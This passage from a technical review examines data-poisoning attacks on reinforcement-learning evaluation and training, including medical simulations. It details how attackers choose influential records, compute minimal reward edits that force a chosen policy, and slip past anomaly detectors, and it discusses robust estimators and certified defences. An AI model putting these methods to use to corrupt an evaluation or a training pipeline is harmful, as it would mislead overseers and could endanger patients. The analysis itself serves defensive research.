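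$$\max_{\Delta}\ \rho\big(\theta^*(\Psi+\Delta),\,\Psi+\Delta\big)\quad\text{where}\quad\theta^*(\Psi+\Delta)=\arg\min_{\theta}L(\theta,\Psi+\Delta)$$

To push it down, the attacker minimizes instead. The problem has two levels because the evaluator refits its model to the data it receives, and the attacker has to anticipate the new fit when choosing each edit.

Nobody can solve this exactly for a dataset of realistic size. The HIV data contain 50,000 steps, and the number of ways to choose 2,500 of them has more than 4,300 digits. Each choice would require a new fit. Two-level problems of this kind are also generally intractable even once the records are chosen.

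Lobo and colleagues therefore use influence functions, a tool from robust statistics that measures how fast a fitted result changes as one data point changes. The influence of record $i$ is

$$I_i=\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial\Psi_i}-\frac{\partial\rho}{\partial\theta}\,H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2L}{\partial\theta\,\partial\Psi_i}$$

The first term is the direct effect of the edit with the fitted model held fixed. The second is the effect of refitting, where $H$ describes how sharply the fitting error rises as the model moves away from its best fit. For small edits, the total change in the estimate is roughly the sum of the separate effects. The attacker can then rank the records by the size of their influence, take the top $\alpha n$, and push each one in the direction that moves the estimate most. In the experiments, $\varepsilon$ limited the sum of the changes to all the measurements in a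 record. Under such a limit, it is most effective to make the whole change to the most influential measurement. The attack then refits the model and shrinks the edits if the estimate has not moved as intended.

An invented example with four records shows the procedure. Each record contains a measurement $x$, taken before treatment, and the patient's return $y$. The evaluator fits a straight line through zero, $y=\theta x$, and uses it to predict the return of a new policy that would treat patients with a measurement of 5. The least-squares slope is $\theta=\sum xy/\sum x^2=3.7/30$, so the estimate before any attack is $5\theta\approx0.617$. The pass mark is 0.65, and the attacker may change one measurement by up to 0.5. The influence of record $i$, meaning the rate at which the estimate changes with $x_i$, is $5(y_i-2\theta x_i)/30$. Changing a measurement affects the estimate only by changing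 the fitted slope.

| Record | $x$ | $y$ | Influence | Predicted gain from lowering $x$ by 0.5 | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.1 | −0.024 | 0.012 | 0.007 |
| B | 2 | 0.3 | −0.032 | 0.016 | 0.012 |
| C | 3 | 0.2 | −0.090 | 0.045 | 0.044 |
| D | 4 | 0.6 | −0.064 | 0.032 | 0.031 |

Record C has the most influence because it lies well below the line. Changing its measurement from 3 to 2.5 raises the estimate to 0.661, and the policy passes. The same change to any other record would leave the estimate below the passing mark.

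The predictions are approximate, and in a larger problem the ranking may miss the most damaging set of edits. A large error therefore proves that an estimator is vulnerable to this attacker, but an estimator with a small error may still be vulnerable, since a better search might do more damage.

### Five estimators and five simulated tasks

Lobo and colleagues attacked five estimators. Bellman residual minimization fits a model of future returns to make each prediction as close as possible to the recorded reward plus the discounted prediction for the next step. Weighted importance sampling weights whole episodes. Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the actions taken up to that step, without normalizing the weights. Consistent per-decision importance sampling does the same but normalizes the weights at every step. The weighted doubly robust estimator starts from a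 fitted model's predictions and corrects their errors with normalized weights.

Edits to a recorded situation can alter these estimates. In the fitted models, an error in one prediction carries back to earlier steps because each prediction is fitted partly to the next. In the weighted methods, the edits distort the estimated behaviour policy and therefore the weights. They can also change which action the evaluation policy would have taken in that situation, and so whether the record counts as evidence about that policy.

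Two of the five tasks are medical. One simulates tumour growth, with a choice at each step of whether to give chemotherapy. The other simulates HIV infection, with six measurements and four treatments. In Mountain Car, a car has to climb out of a valley, and in Cartpole, a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. The fifth task is a grid-world in which a program moves from one corner toward another and earns more the further it gets.

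For each task, Lobo and colleagues trained a policy and fixed it as the evaluation policy. The behaviour policy was a copy that took a random action 5% of the time, or 10% in the HIV task. They chose near-copies to see whether the attack worked when the estimators were at their strongest. Real evaluations are usually harder, since a new policy may often disagree with current practice, as GLUCOSE did. When they raised the share of random actions in the HIV task from 5% to 25%, the error rose from 334% to 427% for Bellman residual minimization and from 118% to 1,489% for the doubly robust estimator.

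### The size of the errors

The table gives the change in the estimate as a percentage of its value before the attack. Each range is a 95% confidence interval for the average of the middle half of ten runs.

| Task | Direction of attack | Bellman residual minimization | Per-decision importance sampling | Weighted importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | down | 343–441 | 1.4–2.4 | 0.0–0.1 |
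| Grid-world | down | 95–98 | 97–98 | 0.0 |
| Cancer | up | 0.85–0.97 | 9.0–10.7 | 0.7 |
| Cartpole | up | 0.0 | 4.5 billion–41 billion | 0.02–0.05 |
| Mountain Car | up | 0.05–0.07 | 98–100 | 100 |

No estimator withstood the attack in every task. Bellman residual minimization failed badly in the HIV task and the grid-world but was almost unaffected in the other three tasks. The doubly robust estimator showed a similar pattern, with an error of 140–893% in the HIV task.

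The most extreme result was for per-decision importance sampling on Cartpole, where the estimate grew to at least 45 million times its original size. The team kept every estimated probability at or above 0.01, but this still allows a ratio of up to 100 at each step, and these ratios can multiply over a long episode. A careful analyst would not believe such an estimate, because each step in the standard version of Cartpole earns one point, so an episode of 100 steps cannot be worth more than 100. Capping the weights would also limit the error.

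The HIV percentages also need some caution, because the team normalized the rewards in that task, which changes the percentages if it moves the zero point. A fall from 0.1 to −0.25 is a change of 350%, but if every value were 10 points higher, the same fall would be about 3.5%. A percentage error would be meaningless for GLUCOSE, whose estimated value was 0.0.

### How many records, and how small a change

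In their discussion of the results, Lobo and colleagues write that corrupting 0.05% of the data points is enough to cause a significant error. They almost certainly meant 5%, because they define $\alpha$ as a fraction and set it to 0.05 in the experiments. In the HIV data, 5% is 2,500 steps, while 0.05% would be 25.

The table's errors are reported for $\alpha=1.0$, which taken literally means that the attacker edited every record. The actual share was probably about 5%, although $\alpha=1.0$ could also mean 1%. In a separate HIV experiment with $\alpha=0.05$ and the same limit on each edit, the error for Bellman residual minimization was 334% with 5% random actions and 427% with 25%. The table's range of 343–441%, from data with 10% random actions, is similar, but twenty times as many edits should have caused much larger errors. According to the paper's introduction, corrupting 3–5% of the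 states also led to errors above 340% in the HIV task and 100% in Mountain Car.

The individual edits are larger than "small" suggests. Each edit could be up to half the typical distance between two recorded situations, where distance is the sum of the differences in all the measurements. The attack puts all of the change into one measurement. If the six HIV measurements varied by similar amounts, an edit at the limit would move one of them by about three times the typical difference between two records in that measurement. The edits do not always reach the limit, but a clinician might well notice a change of that size.

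Lobo and colleagues tested whether two standard anomaly detectors could find the edits, and concluded that the altered records are not readily distinguishable from the originals. The results are more mixed than that. With the doubly robust estimator, a detector called an isolation forest flagged these shares of the records:

| Task | Altered records flagged | Genuine records flagged |
|---|---|---|
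| Cancer | 100% | 26% |
| HIV | 47% | 16% |
| Grid-world | 100% | 90% |

The grid-world result is useless because the detector flagged nearly everything. In the cancer task, an analyst who set aside every flagged step would have removed the whole attack, but also about a quarter of the genuine data. The second detector, local outlier factor, compares the density of the data around each point with the density around its neighbours. With this estimator, it caught at most 8% of the altered records. The attack was not designed to evade either detector, so an attacker who knew which one the hospital used might avoid detection more often.

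### Why the weighted estimate usually held

Lobo and colleagues describe the effect on the two normalized estimators, weighted and consistent per-decision importance sampling, as almost negligible, and suggest that normalizing the weights limits the importance of any one data point. Their Mountain Car results contradict the general claim of an almost negligible effect, with errors of 100% for the weighted estimator and 47–99% for the consistent per-decision one.

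The amount of usable data probably explains the difference. The evaluation policy always takes the same action in a given situation, so an episode gets almost no weight unless the behaviour policy took that action at every step. If the behaviour policy picks its random actions evenly from those available, this condition is met by about 20 of the 1,000 HIV episodes, about 140 of the 500 grid-world episodes, and only one or two of the 250 Mountain Car episodes, which are 150 steps long. A single edit that changes the evaluation policy's preferred action can remove a matching episode from the estimate.

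An error of exactly 100% with no spread between runs suggests that every weight had shrunk to almost zero and the program returned an estimate of zero. If so, the weighted estimator failed, but it was already unreliable before the attack because there was so little matching data. An analyst who checked the effective sample size would have had reason to reject it.

In the other four tasks, the weighted estimator was protected more simply, because it is an average of the recorded returns and no change to the weights can move it outside their range. The attacker did not alter the rewards, and the episodes that carried weight had all followed the same policy, so their returns were probably similar. Reweighting similar returns barely changes their average. An attacker can move the estimate further when the returns vary more. In the two-hour insulin example, they range from 0 to 1, so changing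 the weights alone could move the estimate from 0.6 to almost any value in that range.

This also explains the apparent conflict with Ozisik and Thomas, who found that one added trajectory defeats a test based on weighted importance sampling. Their attacker chooses the return and weight of the added trajectory, whereas the attacker in the DOPE experiments controls neither directly. The DOPE method allows edits to rewards as well as situations, but the experiments edited only situations. The near-zero errors therefore support weighted importance sampling only against an attacker who cannot change outcomes or add trajectories, and only where many trajectories match the new policy.

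### When an error changes the verdict

Lobo and colleagues measured errors in estimates and applied no approval rule, so their percentages do not show how often a hospital would reach the wrong decision. In the four-record example, the edit to record C causes an error of 7.1%, which is enough to get the policy approved when the pass mark is 0.65 but not when it is 0.70.

In the grid-world simulation, the attack on Bellman residual minimization cut the evaluation policy's estimated value to between 2% and 5% of its original size. The behaviour policy was nearly identical to the evaluation policy and should have had a similar value, so a rule requiring a new policy to match the current one would have rejected the evaluation policy. That rejection would probably have been wrong, because the evaluation policy differs only in dropping the random actions.

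In Cartpole, by contrast, the attack multiplied an estimate by millions without causing a false approval. The evaluation policy was presumably at least as good as the current policy, which was a noisier copy of it, so it should have been approved anyway. The same reasoning applies to the cancer task and Mountain Car, where the attack also raised the estimates. Demonstrating a false approval would have required an evaluation policy that was worse than the current one.

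Economics research on influential observations measures changes in the conclusion more directly. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) presents a method for estimating the smallest share of the data an analyst would have to drop to reverse a conclusion. For some high-profile economic studies, less than 1% was enough, even where the standard errors were small. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applies the method to gene activity. It ranks the observations by influence and counts down the list until the predicted result changes sign or loses significance. The approximation is most accurate for the most worrying results, those that change when only a few observations are dropped.

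An analyst could use the same approach for a policy and report how many edits of a given size would move its estimate across the pass mark. In the four-record example, one edit is enough for a mark of 0.65, while a mark of 0.70 takes two, since changing both C and D raises the estimate to 0.702. A hospital could compare the number of edits with the number of records an intruder could plausibly alter, which it cannot do with a percentage error.

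### Random errors and less informed attackers

The experiments included three weaker attacks for comparison, each limited to 5% of the records. In the first, the team chose both the records and the edits at random. In the second, they chose records at random but edited them in the most damaging direction. In the third, they adapted a well-known attack on image classifiers and chose edits that made the evaluator's model fit worse, without targeting the policy's value.

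The random edits and the adapted image attack caused no significant error. These results are relevant to the objection to Ozisik and Thomas that a worst-case attacker may have little in common with ordinary mistakes, because random errors of the same size and number did little harm, at least in these simulations. *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* (2023) reports a similar pattern in policy learning, where adversarial corruption hurt every tested algorithm more than random corruption.

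Well-chosen edits to randomly selected records were much more effective. In the cancer and HIV tasks, they did nearly as much damage as the full attack. Lobo and colleagues suggest that the records in those tasks had similar influence. An intruder who could reach only one ward's records might therefore still cause most of the error if they knew which way to change them.

The experiments assume a white-box attacker with full knowledge of the evaluator and the data, which is a demanding requirement. None of them tested what an attacker could do with an approximate copy of the evaluator or only part of the data. The fitted models are linear, because calculating influence for larger neural networks takes a lot of computation. For Cartpole and Mountain Car, the linear models take their inputs from the inner layer of a trained neural network, so an attacker who could alter only the raw readings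 might have to find readings that produced the required inputs.

The graphs in the paper also make the attack look more regular than it is, because the steady rise in error with the size of the edits is partly a product of the search. When Lobo and colleagues searched for the size of an edit, they required the error to be at least as large as the error already found with a smaller limit. They explain that a steady increase is otherwise difficult to achieve.

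### Estimators built to withstand corruption

Many robust estimators are designed for noise, not for errors that an attacker places where they do the most damage. *Robust Offline Reinforcement learning with Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2023) applies median of means to off-policy evaluation, taking the median of group averages as the robust temporal-difference method does. The number of groups depends on the desired confidence, not on how many records might be false. At 95% confidence, the formula gives 30 groups. An attacker who put one false record in each of 15 groups could then move the median as far as they liked, however large the dataset was.

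*Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* uses the median against an attacker, and there the number of groups grows with the expected amount of corruption. The paper first shows that ordinary temporal-difference learning has no protection. If each reward has a small probability $p$ of being false, the estimate settles at

$$(1-p)\times\text{true value}+p\times\text{value implied by the false rewards}$$

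An attacker who can report rewards of any size can thus produce any estimate. With $p=0.001$, raising an estimate from 0.6 to 1 would take false rewards that imply a value of about 400. If rewards have known limits and genuine values cannot exceed 1, checking that every reward is within its limits would hold the increase to 0.0004.

Where they do not, the paper's robust method keeps the error within a bound that does not depend on how extreme the false rewards are. The user must supply the corruption rate and an estimate of how quickly the starting point stops affecting the process. The guarantee covers only false rewards that appear at random steps, in data collected under the policy being evaluated. The edits in the DOPE experiments fall outside it because they alter situations rather than rewards, at steps the attacker chooses, in data from another policy.

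Behnamnia, Aminian and colleagues (2025), in *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning*, propose an estimator for noisy rewards and noisy estimates of the behaviour policy. It is designed for records of a single decision. With $X_i$ for the weighted reward in record $i$ and a negative number $\lambda$ chosen by the user, the estimate is

$$\hat V=\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\lambda X_i}\right)$$

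A very large $X_i$ adds almost nothing to the sum, so it has almost no effect on the estimate. This also protects against added records. $k$ fabricated records can raise the estimate by at most $\ln(1+k/n)/|\lambda|$, however large their weights. With 1,500 genuine records and $\lambda=-0.1$, the limit is 0.007 for one fabricated record and 0.32 for 49. The ordinary importance-sampling estimate has no limit that holds regardless of the weights.

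The estimator limits the influence of large values but not small ones, so an attacker can still use small values to cause a false rejection. It also underestimates the average on honest data. In a test by Behnamnia and colleagues with occasional very large values and a true average of 1, it was too low by about 0.16 at every sample size from 10 to 10,000. Its mean squared error was still much smaller than the plain average's, at 0.053 against 0.838 for the largest sample. A hospital that used it would get steadier estimates but might reject some policies that deserved approval.

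Distributionally robust evaluation is more pessimistic and reports the lowest value consistent with any distribution within a set distance of the data. Analysts mainly use it to allow for future patients who differ from past ones, but it can also account for false records if the distance is large enough. A simple version for ordinary importance sampling is to discard the $k$ largest weighted returns. If an attacker has added at most $k$ records, the average of the rest cannot exceed the estimate from the genuine records alone, because any fabricated return that remains is no larger than a genuine one that was discarded. This can lower the estimate sharply, as in the two-hour example, where losing the top record cut it by more than half.

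None of these estimators is guaranteed to withstand the edits that Lobo and colleagues tested, which can shift many weights or predictions moderately without creating any extreme values. Methods such as the one in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) learn a policy from corrupted records, but that policy still needs a trustworthy evaluation. Protecting the records may not be enough either. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on High-dimensional Offline Bandits* (Hosseini, Najafi and Soleymani Baghshah, 2026) studies an attacker who alters the reward model that scores the candidates and leaves the data unchanged.

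Influence functions can also help the defender. Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues use them to find the records whose removal would change an estimate most, and show those records to medical experts (*Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, 2020). In tests on medical simulations and real intensive-care data, this method revealed weaknesses in the evaluation. It should work best against an attack that depends on a few unusual records. If influence is spread evenly, as it seems to have been in the cancer and HIV simulations, thousands of edited steps may each contribute a little, and the experts would have no short list to check.

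## Theory and simulation of policies steered by altered rewards

Reward poisoning means altering the rewards in a policy's training data while leaving the recorded situations and actions alone. In *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019), Ma, Sun and colleagues proved that an attacker with this ability can make a simple learner adopt any policy they choose. In their simulation of a vehicle, changing 10 of 400 rewards was enough to make it stop in the wrong place. Later papers studied attackers who know less, attackers who act while the policy is still learning, and several defences. All of this evidence comes from proofs and simulations.

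### The smallest change that teaches a chosen policy

For each action in each situation, the learner in this analysis uses the file to average the rewards and estimate how likely each next situation is. It then computes the policy that would be best if those estimates were correct. The attacker knows the file and the learner's method, and may change any reward by any amount.

Write $r^0$ for the recorded rewards, $r$ for the altered ones and $\pi^\dagger$ for the policy the attacker wants. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the return the learner expects from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. The attacker solves

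$$\min_{r}\ \lVert r-r^0\rVert$$

subject to three conditions:

$$\hat R(s,a)=\text{average altered reward for action }a\text{ in situation }s$$

$$Q(s,a)=\hat R(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[Q\big(s',\pi^\dagger(s')\big)\Big]$$

$$Q\big(s,\pi^\dagger(s)\big)\ \ge\ Q(s,a)+m\quad\text{for every other action }a$$

The first two conditions describe how the learner computes expected returns from the file. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_{s'}$ stands for the average over possible next situations, weighted by the learner's estimated probabilities. The third requires the attacker's preferred action to have a higher expected return than any other action in every situation, by a margin $m$, so that there are no ties. All three are linear, so standard software can find the smallest successful attack exactly, whereas the attacker in the DOPE experiments had to rely on approximations.

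Some change to the rewards can make the learner adopt any policy the attacker chooses, because the attacker can set the reward to $(1-\gamma)m$ for the preferred action in each situation and to $-\gamma m$ for every other action. These rewards give the preferred action and the others expected returns of $m$ and 0, respectively, though the change may be large.

Ma and colleagues illustrate the attack with two states, A and B, and two actions, staying or moving to the other state. Staying earns a reward of 1, moving earns 0, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9. The dataset has one record for each action in each state. The best policy is to stay, but the attacker wants the learner to move every time, with a margin of 1.

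| Action, in either state | Recorded reward | Expected return | Altered reward | Expected return after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | 1 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Move | 0 | 9 | 1 | 10 |

Staying forever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. Moving once and then staying earns 0.9 × 10, or 9. Because the two states are alike, the difference between the actions equals the difference between their immediate rewards. The attacker has to make moving better than staying by 1, when it was worse by 1. The smallest change that does this subtracts 1 from the reward for staying and adds 1 to the reward for moving in both states. Its size, measured as the square root of the sum of the four squared changes, is 2.

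Here the smallest sufficient change reverses every reward in the file, and much of the size of that change is due to the margin. With a margin of 0.1, the altered rewards would be 0.45 for staying and 0.55 for moving, and the cost would fall to 1.1.

The total change an attacker must make to the rewards grows with the amount of data. If the file had 100 records of each action in each state, the attacker would have to shift the average of each hundred by 1, either by changing every record by 1 or by changing one record in each hundred by 100. The changes would add up to 400 in both cases, instead of 4. For an attacker who adds fabricated trajectories to a safety test, the number needed grows only with the square root of the size of the file.

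Ma and colleagues also ran the attack in three larger simulations. They computed it twice for each one, first to make the overall change as small as possible and then to favour changing few records.

| Task | Size of recorded rewards | Size of smallest change | Rewards changed in the second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid-world, path through penalty cells | 21.61 | 2.64 | 1 |
| Grid-world, path to a more distant goal | 11.09 | 0.38 | 12 of 124 |
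| Vehicle | 112.94 | 0.73 | 10 of 400 |

In the first grid-world, the learner normally takes a detour around cells that deduct 10 points each. The second version of the attack changed only the reward for one action at the goal, from 0 to 3.27. Because the learner stays at the goal forever, it could now collect 3.27 points at every step, so arriving sooner was worth losing 20 points by crossing two penalty cells. An analyst who knew that the learner should earn nothing after reaching the goal would spot this edit at once.

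The vehicle learns from 400 random movements to drive to a particular point and stop there. After the attack, it drove to a point one unit away. The learned policy matched the attacker's exactly. It reacted to position and speed in nearly the same way as the policy learned from unaltered data, and differed almost entirely in its destination. Ma and colleagues call this a dramatic change in behaviour, which seems too strong for a vehicle that still drives normally. The task's true penalty is half the squared distance from the correct point, plus terms for speed and force, so standing at the wrong point adds a penalty of 0.5 at every step.

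### Altering rewards while the policy learns

Some policies learn from live feedback, so an attacker has to alter each reward as it arrives. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, studied this case for Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of expected returns and corrects one entry after each step:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\eta)\,Q(s,a)+\eta\Big(r+\delta+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big)$$

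Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the reward, at most $\Delta$ in either direction. The learner usually takes the action with the highest entry and occasionally a random one.

If the attacker adds $\Delta$ to every reward for ever, each entry ends up too high by $\Delta+\gamma\Delta+\gamma^2\Delta$ and so on, which is $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$. No attack can do more than that in the long run. To reverse the order of two actions, the attacker can at most raise one by this amount and lower the other by the same amount. If $g$ is the difference in true expected return between the best action and the one the attacker wants, in the situation where that difference is largest, the attack must therefore fail in the long run when

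$$\Delta<\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,g$$

Zhang and colleagues also constructed an attack that is certain to succeed when

$$\Delta>\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\,g$$

At $\gamma=0.9$, the second threshold is 19 times the first. In the two-state example, where $g$ is 1, the thresholds are 0.05 and 0.95. An attacker who always makes the same change to the same action needs slightly more than 0.5, which is not close to either threshold. For moving to be the better action in both states, the two rewards for moving must together exceed the two for staying. They start 2 behind, and four changes of size $\Delta$ can make up at most $4\Delta$, so $\Delta$ must exceed 0.5.

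The main simulation is a row of five cells with a goal at one end. Each move gives a reward of -0.1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The attacker wants the learner to walk away from the goal and keep bumping into the wall at the other end. Attacks limited to 0.1, which is between the thresholds of 0.0069 and 0.132, also worked, although the theory does not guarantee it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that designers could protect a learner by choosing rewards that leave a large gap between the best action and the rest. This helps only where designers can choose the rewards.

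Even a feasible attack may take a long time. An attacker with a fixed rule for changing rewards has to wait until the learner has tried every action in every situation. Suppose a learner moving along a row of cells has come to prefer going left, but picks left or right at random 10% of the time. It goes right with a probability of 0.05, so four consecutive steps to the right happen about once in 160,000 attempts. The wait can grow exponentially with the number of cells.

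An adaptive attacker, which can read the learner's table, can succeed sooner. After each step, it picks a $\delta$ just large enough to make the learner prefer the attacker's chosen direction in the cell the learner has just left. In this way it leads the learner to the most distant cell where it wants to change the policy, sets the preference there, and then moves on to the next most distant. Zhang and colleagues proved that, with a large enough $\Delta$, the number of steps grows only polynomially with the number of situations, provided the attacker wants to control only a few of them. Their bound grows exponentially with the number of controlled situations. With two actions and 10% exploration, each additional controlled situation multiplies the bound's main term by 20.

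For the five-cell row, the fixed attack took about 9,430 steps with $\Delta=0.2$, and the adaptive attack took about 30 with $\Delta=1$. This comparison favors the adaptive attack, because a change of 1 is as large as the reward for reaching the goal and ten times the penalty for a move. With $\Delta=0.1$, adaptive attacks were no faster than fixed ones. Zhang and colleagues proved only an upper limit on the time a fixed attack takes, so the claim that fixed attacks need exponentially many steps depends partly on experiments. As the row grew from 3 to 12 cells, with $\Delta=2$ for every attack, the time for the best fixed attack they found grew roughly exponentially, while the time for adaptive attacks grew linearly.

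### An attack on an unknown learner

It is a strong assumption that the attacker knows the learner's table at every step, and a hospital that trains a policy on its own computers does not have to reveal even which algorithm it uses. Xu, Gumaste and Singh (2024), in *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also object that Ma and colleagues' method assumes the learner will find the best policy overall. Modern algorithms for learning from a fixed dataset avoid actions with little support in the data, because the estimated returns for those actions are unreliable.

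Xu and colleagues turn this caution into a prediction. Whatever the algorithm, they assume that it will find nearly the best policy among those the file supports. The attacker therefore tries to make a bad supported policy look better than all the good ones:

1. Reverse the sign of every reward and train a policy on the result. This yields a policy that is nearly as bad as the data allow.
2. Train a set of good policies, five in the experiments.
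3. Go through the file. Where the recorded action is close to the bad policy's choice, raise the reward, and raise it more the closer they are.
4. Where the recorded action is close to a good policy's choice instead, replace the reward with a low value.

The team tested this on simulated robots that learn to run or hop, always using one algorithm for the attacker and another for the learner. The total change to the rewards equalled the change from reversing the sign of a random 30% of them. Higher scores are better. "Mixed" files combine records from a medium and an expert policy, while "replay" files contain everything a policy recorded as it improved to a medium level.

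| File and learning algorithm | No attack | 30% reversed at random | Xu and colleagues' attack | All reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, mixed, TD3-BC | 91.0 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 13.1 |
| Hopper, mixed, TD3-BC | 105.9 | 99.8 | 82.1 | 16.9 |
| HalfCheetah, replay, IQL | 44.3 | 43.5 | 37.8 | 1.1 |
| Walker, medium, CQL | 81.8 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 67.7 |
| Walker, replay, IQL | 80.2 | 78.7 | 31.9 | −0.2 |
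| Hopper, replay, CQL | 85.2 | 25.1 | 30.3 | 0.7 |

The total score fell by 32% under this attack and by 15% under random reversal. Older attacks that Xu and colleagues adapted for comparison did more damage on two of the six files. One of them, which promotes an arbitrary policy, reduced the HalfCheetah replay score to 1.7. The new attack did the most damage overall, but a defender who prepared only for it would miss attacks that are worse on some files.

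Altering rewards can do more damage when the data contains many poor decisions for the learner to imitate. The Walker medium file contained few bad actions because a single policy of medium quality had produced all the records, so the learner still scored 67.7 with every reward reversed.

This attacker needs no knowledge of the learner but needs the entire file and must make large changes to the rewards. Reversing 30% of the rewards produces a change equal to about 60% of the total size of all the rewards, whereas the second version of the vehicle attack produced a change of 0.26%. The tasks and aims are too different for a precise comparison, but an attacker who does not know the algorithm probably has to make much more visible changes.

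### Inferring the true rewards from the altered ones

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, base a defense on the pattern left by an attacker who changes the rewards as little as possible. Such an attack leaves the target policy ahead of its closest rivals by exactly the margin the attacker chose. In the two-state example, moving beats staying by exactly 1 in both states after the attack. A defender who sees this pattern can infer which actions the attack may have made look worse than they are.

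The defender then considers every set of true rewards that could have produced the altered file, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result. If episodes in the two-state example start in either state with equal probability, this defence gives a policy that stays half the time and moves half the time. Its value is 5 under every plausible set of true rewards, compared with 0 for the attacker's policy and 10 for the best policy under the real rewards.

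Banihashem and colleagues prove that the defence policy's true score is at least as high as its score on the altered rewards, which gives the user a guaranteed minimum. They also prove that, unless a further condition holds, the defence policy can still be worse than the one the attacker wanted. In a simulated chain of four states, the attacker's policy had a true score of −0.42, the defence policy 0.03 and the best policy 0.34, so the defence recovered about 60% of the loss. The figure's caption appears to swap the true and altered rewards, and these numbers assume that correction.

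To use the defence, the defender must assume an upper limit on the attacker's margin. This paper measures the margin in average reward per step, so it is 0.95 in the two-state example. If the defender assumes at most 0.9, the method treats the file as genuine and returns the attacker's policy unchanged. If the defender assumes 1 but there was no attack, and moving really is better, the method gives up half the available value without any benefit. An attacker who knows about the defence can choose a larger margin, but this requires larger changes to the rewards.

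Random noise also weakens the defence, because it breaks the exact ties that the defender uses to recognize an attack. In the experiments, noise added after the attack did more harm than noise added before it, although the defence still performed better than no defence. Looser matching improved performance with noisy rewards but reduced it with clean ones.

### Votes among separately trained policies

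In *COPA*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2022) make no assumption about the attacker's aims and allow the attacker to rewrite whole trajectories, including situations and actions. Their method divides the training file into, say, 50 parts, trains a separate policy on each, and chooses each action by a vote of the 50 policies. A fixed formula assigns each trajectory to a part using only that trajectory's contents, so adding or removing one trajectory affects only one policy. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, since the old and new versions may belong to different parts.

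Each corrupted voter can move one vote from the leading action to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two, so the choice is safe against $K$ changes if the lead is greater than $2K$. If 35 policies vote to brake and 15 to accelerate, the lead is 20 and the certificate covers nine added or removed trajectories, or four replaced ones.

Even a unanimous vote among 50 policies cannot certify more than about 25 changes, however many trajectories the file contains. That is less than 0.5% of a training set the size of GLUCOSE's, which has 5,228 patients. Dividing the file into more parts raises the limit but gives each policy less data to learn from. With 50 parts, each policy would learn from about 105 of GLUCOSE's patients.

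A second certificate gives a lower limit on the total reward of an episode. Wu and colleagues compute this limit by following every sequence of actions that an attacker with a given budget could cause and taking the lowest total reward. They assume that every episode starts in the same situation and that each action always has the same result. These assumptions suit the three simulators they used, two Atari games and a driving task, but not patients, who respond differently to the same dose.

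Certified budgets varied considerably between tasks and were largest in Freeway, a road-crossing game where the right action seldom changes from one moment to the next. Counting votes from several recent moments together increased the Freeway budgets further. In Breakout and the driving task, where the right action can change suddenly, counting only votes on the current situation often gave better certificates.

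The action certificate guarantees only that the combined policy acts as it would have without the attack. If 50 policies trained on clean data agree on a harmful dose, that dose receives the strongest possible certificate. A later method, *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), uses noise during training instead of votes.

### Learning by weighted imitation

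Other researchers have tried to find learning algorithms that lose little performance when some records are wrong. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* provides much of the theory. According to Wu and colleagues, it proves that robust learning is harder from a fixed dataset than through live interaction, at least in environments with a linear structure.

*Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption* tests algorithms by adding random noise to 30% of the records, corrupting the situations, actions, rewards or next situations in turn. Two leading algorithms, EDAC and MSG, lost much of their performance. Plain imitation of the recorded actions lost only 0.4% on average, but it performed worse to begin with because it ignores which actions led to good returns.

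IQL, one of the algorithms in Xu and colleagues' experiments, combines the two approaches by imitating recorded actions but giving more weight to those with better expected returns. A false reward therefore changes the weight of a recorded action without adding a new one. IQL withstood three of the four kinds of corruption well but had difficulty with false next situations, because these produce a few extreme estimates of future return that dominate the fitting.

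The paper's improved version, RIQL, puts all measurements on a common scale and penalizes large errors in proportion to their size instead of their square. It also trains several estimates of each return and uses one from the lower part of their range, which is less erratic than always taking the lowest.

The paper also limits how much value corruption can cost IQL. Apart from ordinary imitation errors, the loss is at most

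$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}}$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $\zeta$ the total corruption in $N$ records, and $M$ a number of at least 1 that is larger when the data cover the policy poorly. The limit shrinks toward zero only if the corrupted share does. It is also very loose. With $\gamma=0.99$, rewards between −1 and 1, $M=1$ and an average corruption of 0.01 per record, it allows a loss of 2,000, although no two policies could differ by more than 200. The bound explains how the error scales but would not reassure a hospital.

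Tests with random noise can also underestimate the harm an attacker can do to IQL. In Xu and colleagues' Walker replay experiment, IQL's performance fell far more under the targeted attack than under random reversal. RIQL's changes mainly address extreme values, and an attack that shifts many rewards moderately in a consistent direction may not produce extreme values.

### What an honest evaluation would catch

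Most of these attacks produce policies that perform badly in ordinary situations, so an evaluation with clean data should reject them. In the two-state example, the policy that always moves has a true value of 0, compared with 10 for the policy that always stays. The policy that walks into the wall never reaches the goal. With a valid bound and separate clean data, the approval rule still limits false approvals to $\delta$, however the attacker influenced training.

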